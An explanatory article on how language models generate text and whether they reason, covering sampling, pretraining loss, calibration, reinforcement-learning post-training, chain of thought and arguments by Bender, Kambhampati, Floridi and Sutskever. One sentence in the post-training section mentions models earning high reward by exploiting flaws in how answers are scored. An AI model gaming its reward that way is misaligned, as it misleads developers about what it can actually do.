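# Do generative AI models reason and weigh options, or only predict probable text?

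## How a generative model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them all kinds of questions, including moral ones. Suppose a user writes, "I promised my brother I'd help him move house tonight, but a stranger outside needs a lift to hospital. May I break the promise?" A current model will typically reply that promises matter but an emergency can outweigh one, and suggest phoning the brother to explain. If a person gave that reply, most listeners would assume that the person had weighed the promise against the stranger's need. People disagree about whether anything like that weighing happens in the model, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the model produces its text.

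Generative models produce new examples of the kind of data they learned from. They include language models, image generators and models that design proteins, but the dispute about reasoning is mostly about language models.

### One prediction, step by step

The model builds its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) explains the process using GPT-2, the last model whose architecture OpenAI fully disclosed. Software first cuts the user's text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries ("induction" is number 14355), and some recent models have more than 200,000.

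The number that identifies a token carries no meaning, so the model looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers called an embedding. The largest GPT-2 model uses 1,600 numbers per token, and the largest GPT-3 model uses 12,288. Training adjusts these vectors until words used in similar contexts, such as "buy" and "purchase", have similar vectors. The model also adds a vector for each token's position because the next step doesn't otherwise account for word order.

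That step is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, the model computes three others: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The total measures how much the second token matters to the first. The model turns these totals into weights, takes the weighted sum of the values, and uses it to update the first token's vector. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the vector for "it" has to take in information from "class" and not from "student". Many of these calculations, called attention heads, run in parallel, and each can track a different relation between words. A more conventional neural network then transforms the vectors further. Attention and this network make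 up one block, and the largest GPT-3 stacks 96 of them. Engineers call this design a transformer.

GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, in its matrices. Training sets their values and no programmer writes them, which is one reason the model's designers cannot simply look up how it reaches an answer.

After the last block, a final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

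$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the reply so far is "In this case you should probably" and only three continuations are possible, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities.

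| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| keep | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ask | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the likeliest tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

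Which token is drawn affects the rest of the reply. At temperature 1, about one reply in four would continue with "keep", and the model would then predict every later token from text that has begun to favour the brother. Factual answers vary for the same reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

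The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Conversely, any assignment of probabilities to whole texts implies a probability for each next word. Kalai and colleagues conclude that, from a purely statistical standpoint, calling a model "autocomplete" means no more than noting that human speakers also produce one word at a time. But their argument leaves out how the model computes its probabilities, and the dispute about reasoning is largely about that computation.

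### What the probabilities mean after pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed the model real text, have it assign probabilities to the next token, and compare the result with the token that actually came next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum_i p(i)\,\log q(i)$$

where $q(i)$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $p(i)$ is 1 for the token that really followed and 0 for all the others. The sum therefore shrinks to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the text in the example went on with "help", the loss would be about 0.4. If it went on with "ask", the loss would be about 2.4. An optimisation procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Anthropic, the company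 that makes Claude, lists the ingredients for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given the question about the promise, it might continue with a second reader's letter, as in an advice column.

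The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A base model's 0.67 for "help" is therefore an estimate that about two thirds of texts like this one continue with "help", not an estimate of the chance that helping the stranger is right.

For factual questions, the two kinds of estimate are often close. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, used a second model to group answers with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models of many sizes, from several companies, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the loss. A model that was 70%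 confident but right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by giving its most likely answer less probability, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain. Their claim that pretraining reaches this state is partly conjecture, although their experiments support it.

A model that predicts text well still produces false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern from which the model could work out the missing dates, but it tends to give a date anyway because a date is the likely continuation.

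### From an estimate of text to a policy

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations, which teach it to answer a question instead of following it with another question. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

For a question like the one about the promise, the score usually comes from preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory collected 66,000 pairs of answers and used an earlier model to judge which answer in each pair was more helpful. It then trained a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model could then score new answers.

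In mathematics and programming, a program can score answers more directly, by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against test cases. Researchers call such scores verifiable rewards, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites them as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

DeepSeek-AI gives the procedure for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Rules scored them for correctness and for keeping to the required format. The training algorithm then computed how far each score lay above or below the group's average:

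$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point while the rest earn 0, the mean, excluding the format score, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers those in the wrong ones, without needing a worked solution.

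The vocabulary of this field helps to say what has changed. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, map these terms onto text: the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. Training maximises

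$$U(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The first term is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, scaled by a constant $c$. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the language fluent and makes it harder for the model to get a high reward by exploiting flaws in how answers are scored.

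The reward term doesn't measure how common a continuation is. If 60% of the training texts that answer a puzzle give a popular wrong answer and 40% give the right one, a perfect estimator of text would answer wrongly 60% of the time. A policy rewarded only for correct answers would almost always give the right one, provided that training fully succeeded and the penalty was small. The model's probabilities estimate how text continues after pretraining, but reinforcement learning changes them to earn reward, so they no longer exactly reflect what is probable in the training data.

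*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that training for high average reward can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the post-trained versions of their models were no longer reliably calibrated. The effect on calibration may depend on the training method. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning alone had a calibration error of 0.156, which was 0.042 higher than that of its counterpart without reasoning training. For a model trained first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, the error fell slightly, from 0.146 to 0.12.

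Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can only predict tokens because developers pretrained it to do so. This inference leaves out post-training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Rejecting this argument against reasoning in models does not show that they reason.

Reward training often moves the policy only a little from the original estimate. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a base model with two reward-trained versions of it. The probabilities had hardly changed at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. The improvement came from the few positions that had changed. When the researchers replaced fewer than 4% of the base model's tokens with choices of the version that had changed less, accuracy on a hard mathematics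 exam rose from about 8% to about 25%, the level of the reward-trained model. Putting about 30 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers undid the gain. Even where the two models differed most, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

One cause is that the method can only reward what the model happens to write. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that began with a 3.5% chance of writing it learned to do so after a slow start, and one that began at 0.5% never did. When they gave partial credit for near misses, however, models could learn behaviour that had almost no probability in the base model. The algorithm also matters. The method in *Rebellious Student* (2026) made a token with a base probability below 0.001 the most probable one more than ten times as often as the methods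 it was compared with. A reward-trained model is thus a modified estimator of text, and how much it is modified depends on the training recipe.

No program can check an answer about a broken promise. The even-handed tone of the model's reply may come partly from the texts it learned from, the example conversations and the preference scores, but readers cannot tell from the reply alone how much each contributed.

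### The chain of thought and the reasoning model

Many current models write a good deal of text, called a chain of thought, before the answer the user sees. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the chain of thought as a way of wording prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example with only the answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

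The benefit follows from the loop described above. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next prediction, so the "3" is already in the text when the model reaches the addition. A longer text also gives a hard problem more rounds of computation, but more rounds are not enough by themselves. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of the steps, accuracy was about the same as without a chain of thought. Putting the steps after the answer did not help either.

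In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) improved a model's answers without worked examples by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. Accuracy on common-sense questions did not generally improve.

Developers then trained models to produce the step-by-step text that prompts had elicited. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison describes it in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on each question. On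 the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way, mostly by rewards for correct results, to write intermediate text before it answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how little instruction the training needs. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and the rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format was followed. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although DeepSeek-AI had not asked for it, the model's chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with passages that checked earlier steps or tried another approach, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The chains were also hard to read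 and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added example conversations and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

A reasoning model may therefore write at length about the brother and the stranger before it begins its visible reply. The user may never see that text. OpenAI, for example, chose to show a summary of o1's chain of thought and withhold the original. The original may or may not correctly describe what produced the answer.

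Developers can also add computation without adding text. A looped transformer can run the same pass over its input several times before it produces a token, as *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI uses such a design in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 model, though the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka treats accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

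## The view that models only estimate probable text

Sceptics about reasoning in language models base their argument on the token-by-token loop described above. Training for reward changes the probabilities but not the loop. On this view, the advice about the broken promise is only probable text, and any weighing of options was done by the people who wrote the training texts.

This view combines three claims, and people often use an argument for one as if it supported the others. The first is that the model has no grasp of what "brother" or "hospital" refers to. The second is that it gets its answers by recombining old material, not by inference. The third is that its replies look like judgements because the training texts contained judgements. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a pocket calculator attaches no meaning to its digits, but it still follows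 a procedure that adds any two numbers that fit on its display.

### Meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), made the best-known case about meaning. They use "form" for any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Speakers produce forms for a purpose, for example to get someone to open a window, and the purpose concerns something outside language. Meaning is then a relation,

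$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains the pair $(e, i)$ whenever speakers can use $e$ to evoke $i$. To understand an expression is to recover $i$ from $e$. A model that trains only on text receives members of $E$ and nothing else. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which pairs belong to $M$, even from vast amounts of text.

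Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, because those messages only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

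Bender and Koller use the story to make a prediction as well as to illustrate a definition. They think that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. When they typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The philosopher John Searle, in contrast, assumes in his Chinese Room that a person who knows no Chinese could follow a rulebook and give answers to Chinese questions that pass for those of someone who understands.

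Current chatbots give usable advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the prediction. But this success does not show that they connect the word "stick" with actual sticks. The octopus had overheard only two people's messages, whereas a modern training corpus covers bears, weapons and emergencies at length, and a model could draw good advice from that text whether or not it connects words with objects.

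A better reply is that training data can contain more than form. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs. They take a program's meaning to be the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. But when developers reward a reasoning model for code that passes test cases, the reward carries information about that function, even if each test yields only a pass or a fail. Developers also train many models on images, and the preference scores used in post-training carry some information about what readers wanted. The 2020 argument therefore applies to base models trained on text alone, but it would need further support to apply to today's assistants.

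Given its definition of meaning, the argument holds for such base models. If meaning pairs an expression with an intent, and the text does not include the intents, then a model cannot learn the pairs from the text alone. No test score could refute this, because the argument rests mainly on the definition. It doesn't rule out inference, however. From "all blickets are gorps" and "Wug is a blicket", anyone can conclude that Wug is a gorp without knowing what the words refer to. Not knowing what words refer to matters more in the case of the promise. Whether a lift to hospital outweighs help with moving a sofa depends on facts about injuries and sofas, and Bender and Koller hold that the reasoning behind a meaningful reply has to connect words with such facts.

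### What "stochastic parrot" predicts

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which also covers biased training data and the potential harms of large models. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. It takes Bender and Koller's argument about form and adds an account of why readers miss the problem. People make sense of a text by picturing its author and guessing what that author believes and wants to convey, even when the text has no author.

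In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the habit to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender accepts that today's models are more complex but maintains that they too manipulate only linguistic form.

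In an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explains that "stochastic parrot" draws on the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding. "Stochastic" signals that the repetition follows a probability distribution and is not word for word, and Bender rejects the reading that a model can only repeat its training data. The phrase also doesn't imply low test scores, since the 2021 paper already allowed that a large model might "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding".

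The phrase does make a claim about what good benchmark scores show. In a debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that getting text out in response to text may look like reasoning but only tests how closely the system models its training data. The 2026 article offers the rival hypothesis that the system models the distribution of words in text and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. Bender adds that a benchmark score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has a theory of how the system gets better-than-chance results. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, writes in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜* (2026) that the paper's target is a faulty inference: people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that fluent models are intelligent.

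Bender's request for a theory is reasonable, but the view that models only estimate probable text needs one too. Saying that a model is "modelling the distribution of words" does not explain how it gets a new problem right.

Bender went too far in saying in the interview that when a likely next word is true or useful, that is by chance. The calibration results described earlier count against this, because chance would not make base models' confidence match their accuracy. People often write true things, so a good estimate of what they write will often be true as well. A weaker claim is correct, which is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting a common falsehood just as it does for predicting a common truth. Later training can correct for this where someone can check the answers.

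The 2021 paper also denies that generated text rests on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio respects the paper but doubts that these denials are equally secure. Intent is the easiest to deny. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, compares the model to a dog that can go to church but cannot be Catholic: the training data preserve the outward form of people sharing thoughts, but not the intent. He finds the denial about the reader hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to tune text towards an imagined reader. The denial of a world model is easier to test than the denial of intent. Researchers can search a network for activations that track the state of affairs a text describes, but they have no comparable test for intent.

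### Reasoning as approximate retrieval

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, calls what models do approximate retrieval. He places it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. The model loosely recombines patterns from its training data to produce an answer, rather than fetching a stored text. His claim is about how models produce answers and doesn't depend on a theory of meaning.

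Kambhampati regards a reasoning model as the same kind of system as other language models, with more specific training. He argues that describing each step before giving a solution is much harder than guessing the solution, so he doubts that the intermediate text reports any inference. In his view, the text instead changes the input to the next prediction and makes it easier to produce text that resembles reasoning. He compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

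The cafeteria problem from the previous section shows how this might work. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", its text resembles many worked school problems in which the next line adds the new delivery, so "3 + 6 = 9" is a probable continuation. The model could write this without working out that the used apples are gone.

Kambhampati attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and code to the ease of checking answers. Code runs or fails, and a proof is correct or not, so developers can reward the attempts that succeed. The model absorbs more and more examples of successful steps and combines them into a plausible result that a checker can accept or reject. When people use the model, ordinary software around it often does some of this checking. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

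On this account, the model never has to learn a general procedure, and it should start to fail when a problem requires steps beyond those its training prepared it for. Kambhampati calls this limit the inference horizon. He thinks newer models have extended it mostly through more examples and clever reward signals.

Some of the evidence on reward training is consistent with this view. The Qwen Pilot Team found that a trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three, which looks more like better selection from existing material than a new method. Kambhampati's group also reports that a model did no worse on a formal task when wrong or irrelevant steps replaced its correct ones.

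Bubeck disagrees, and told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. He attributed an earlier failure, found by Apple researchers, to a training quirk that GPT-5.5 and later models do not have. In May 2026 an OpenAI model also solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and it could not have retrieved the solution because nobody had written one.

Kambhampati is impressed by that result, and his thesis is consistent with it, because a new proof may consist of old steps in a new order. But human mathematicians also combine known steps. If a model selects each step because it fits the current state of the problem, and would do so whatever the problem was about, then retrieving the step is hard to distinguish from applying a rule. If the thesis counts even this as retrieval, it no longer contradicts the claim that models reason.

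Kambhampati's more specific claim, that models mostly do not learn the algorithm behind a reasoning process, can be tested. In long addition, for example, a system that has learned to carry digits should handle 30-digit numbers by the same method as three-digit ones, whether they stand for prices or populations, while a system that recombines examples should get worse as the numbers grow longer and the setting less familiar. The results may vary with the model and the task. Approximate retrieval is therefore the sceptical claim that experiments can most easily refute. It remains a serious hypothesis about particular tasks, but the way models generate text does not guarantee that it holds for all of them.

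### The appearance of an explanation

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models have a stochastic core and only appear to perform abduction. Abduction is inference from an effect to a possible cause: the lawn is wet, so perhaps it rained. Inference to the best explanation also compares possible causes. Someone who finds a laptop missing, a broken lock and footprints by the window might consider whether a burglar took the laptop or a friend borrowed it, and accept whichever explanation better fits all the facts.

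Floridi and colleagues maintain that a model does not compare explanations, even when its answer reads as if it had. Suppose a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then says that the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic might give the same answer, but on their view the model gives it because texts about cars mention both causes and people often finish such an answer by naming the likeliest one. They conclude that models can help people discover hypotheses but do not test them. As evidence, they point to syndromes and studies that models have invented, and to models offering an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

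Their account of probability weakens the argument. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after evidence $e$:

$$P(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose a weak battery has a prior probability of 10% and would stop the car from starting 60% of the time, while thick oil has a prior probability of 5% and would do so 20% of the time. Multiplying each pair gives 6% and 1%, so if the car won't start, a weak battery is six times as probable as thick oil. Some philosophers think that inference to the best explanation is a rougher version of this calculation. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that a Bayesian network, a program that computes such probabilities for a set of causes, effectively performs this kind of inference in medical diagnosis. So a statistical system can evidently infer explanations.

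Proponents of this view could answer that a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not hypotheses. That is true of the final layer, but the network may or may not compare possible causes before giving "battery" a high score, and its answer would read the same either way.

Calling a model "stochastic" does not settle whether it reasons or only predicts text either. Randomness enters only when the software draws a token, and a temperature close to zero nearly removes it without changing how the network computes the token scores. Floridi and colleagues note that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level of description. For example, if Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss lands heads, his clothes look random to anyone who cannot see the coin.

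Their replies to objections are also hard to test. When models outperform people, they suggest that the training data may have contained many similar examples. When models fail on a slightly changed problem, they conclude that the model had learned only a template. Either explanation may be right in a given case, but unless someone checks the training data, no result could count against their view. They also say that OpenAI added nothing extraordinary to successive GPT models apart from scale and broader data, but this omits the reward training behind the reasoning models.

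Proponents of this view are still right that phrases such as "the most likely explanation is" or "an emergency can outweigh a promise" are weak evidence that a model compared anything, because such phrases are common in human writing. But to conclude that no comparison took place, they need evidence about the model's computation.

### Labels, objectives and lookup tables

Some of the disagreement comes from the words people use. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and so assumed what they had to prove. He called such names wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, he advises such a researcher to call the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding.

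Quanta Magazine applies the warning to the terms "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens". If developers had called a chain of thought "intermediate text", anyone who said it recorded thinking would have had to give reasons. Likewise, the sceptics' terms "parrot" and "retrieval" are not evidence that GPT-3's 96 blocks perform no inference.

Millière and Buckner named a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which treats the training objective as a full account of the trained system. The objective specifies what the model should achieve but not how. After "417 + 385 =", a model can lower its loss by memorising the sum, by guessing from similar sums or by adding, and the loss is the same for every method that gives the right token the same probability. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms to leave descendants does not explain how an eye works.

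Floridi and colleagues come close to this fallacy when they infer from the goal of producing probable text that the model only outputs typical causes for typical effects. Bender and Koller avoid it because their argument is about the information in the training data. Kambhampati appeals to how developers train models, but he presents approximate retrieval as a working hypothesis.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems to support the sceptics' view. Programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit within a fixed time, such as an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person for that hour, but only by looking things up, and the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. Block concluded that intelligence depends on the process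 behind the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Sceptics can fairly conclude from this that good answers alone do not prove reasoning. But a language model differs from Block's machine because it is too small to store the list. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are $50{,}257^{20}$ possible messages of 20 tokens, or about $10^{94}$. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, about $10^{70}$ would remain, and GPT-3 has fewer than $10^{12}$ parameters. A model can memorise some passages, but it has to use the same parameters for enormous numbers of different messages, including many that nobody has written before.

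This arithmetic rules out a complete lookup table, but not Kambhampati's looser recombination of patterns. To tell recombination from a general procedure, researchers have to alter problems so that familiar wording no longer helps, or intervene on the model's activations. Interventions could also test whether the model's explanation is only an appearance. Suppose researchers found activations that represented the weak battery and the thick oil. If weakening the first made the model settle on the oil, as it would in a real comparison, the explanation would be more than an appearance.

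## The view that training on prediction and reward produces reasoning

Some researchers accept the sceptics' description of the token loop but draw the opposite conclusion. Text depends on things it doesn't state, such as the sum of two numbers or what a character in a story wants. They argue that a network trained to predict text well enough learns to compute those things because doing so lowers the loss. Rewards for correct answers then further encourage these computations. The advice about the broken promise would still be probable text, but the network might determine which text is probable by comparing the promise with the emergency.

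### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA (transcript in Thompson, 2023, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*). He asks the listener to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever concludes that the better a network predicts that word, the better it understands the book. He calls text a projection of the world, and thinks that a network can compress text really well only by learning something about the process that produced it.

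Following the clues in a detective novel can reduce a model's pretraining loss. Suppose the novel has five suspects. A model that gives each of them an equal chance has a loss of 1.61 on the culprit's name. A model that has followed the clues and puts 90% on the right name has a loss of 0.11.

Sutskever also cites as evidence an early network that OpenAI trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was favourable. He adds that networks trained on text alone rate red as closer to orange than to blue, so text evidently contains some information about colours.

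Huang said that predicting the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever answered that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept and that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet at the level of its other abilities. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), the company's own account of the conversation, he suggested that the capability might be yet to come.

The argument shows that a network would predict better if it worked out who the culprit was, but it leaves open whether training would make it do so, because there are easier ways to improve the guess. The network could pick the least suspicious character, who is often the culprit in such books, or draw on a review in the training data that gives away the ending. The gain is also very small on average. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long, reducing the loss on one token by 1.5 lowers the average loss by 0.000015, and a network of limited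 size may do better to use its parameters for more frequent words. A network could therefore reach a very low average loss without ever working out who committed a murder.

Even a network that predicts one kind of text almost perfectly may not have learned the procedure that a person would expect. Millière and Buckner, who describe prediction as a selection pressure on a model's internal states, give the example of Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. It makes legal moves, but later research suggests that it relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Sutskever himself has become more critical of what training achieves. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

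Reward training removes the problem of the small average, because if developers reward a model only for naming the right culprit, its whole score depends on that one word. But the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached the name, so a shortcut that works gets the same reward as an inference. The argument therefore succeeds only if a transformer can carry out a procedure with many dependent steps and can learn that procedure more easily than the shortcuts. There is now theoretical work and some experimental work on both points.

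### Why writing steps adds computing power

Consider a ball under the left of three cups, and ten swaps. The letters stand for the left, middle and right positions.

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups exchanged | L–M | M–R | L–M | L–R | M–R | L–M | L–R | M–R | L–R | L–M |
| Ball afterwards | M | R | R | L | L | M | M | R | L | M |

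A model that writes out the bottom row needs very little computation for each entry, because it only reads the last position it wrote and the next swap, and there are only nine combinations of the two. A model that has to answer immediately gets a single pass through its layers. Within a pass, information only moves up from one layer to the next, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another. The model could still merge the swaps in pairs, reducing ten to five, then three, two and one. A network with 96 layers can easily handle these four rounds, but longer lists need more rounds and the number of layers is fixed.

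The three-cup example is only an illustration, because a mathematical shortcut avoids the extra rounds however long the list is. Nobody knows such a shortcut for five objects, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from writing tokens before it answers in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The gain depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input, $n$. One of their benchmarks is the finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and changes state by a rule each time it reads a symbol, as in the cup game.

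| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems that yield to a fixed number of parallel rounds; it cannot follow every finite-state machine |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but it still cannot tell in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Follow any finite-state machine |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Taken over all such powers, solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

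Behind the table is a pair of bounds:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The left side means that this set includes every problem a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in $t(n)$ steps. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, and the transformer uses attention to find what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. The right side limits the gain from writing tokens, since a Turing machine can solve every problem in the set in $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

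The claims about what transformers cannot do assume that widely believed but unproved conjectures in complexity theory are true and that numbers inside the network have limited precision. The claims about what they can do assume an idealised form of attention, which splits its weight equally among the tokens it selects, and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. More importantly for the dispute, Merrill and Sabharwal show that suitable parameters exist, but do not show that training finds them.

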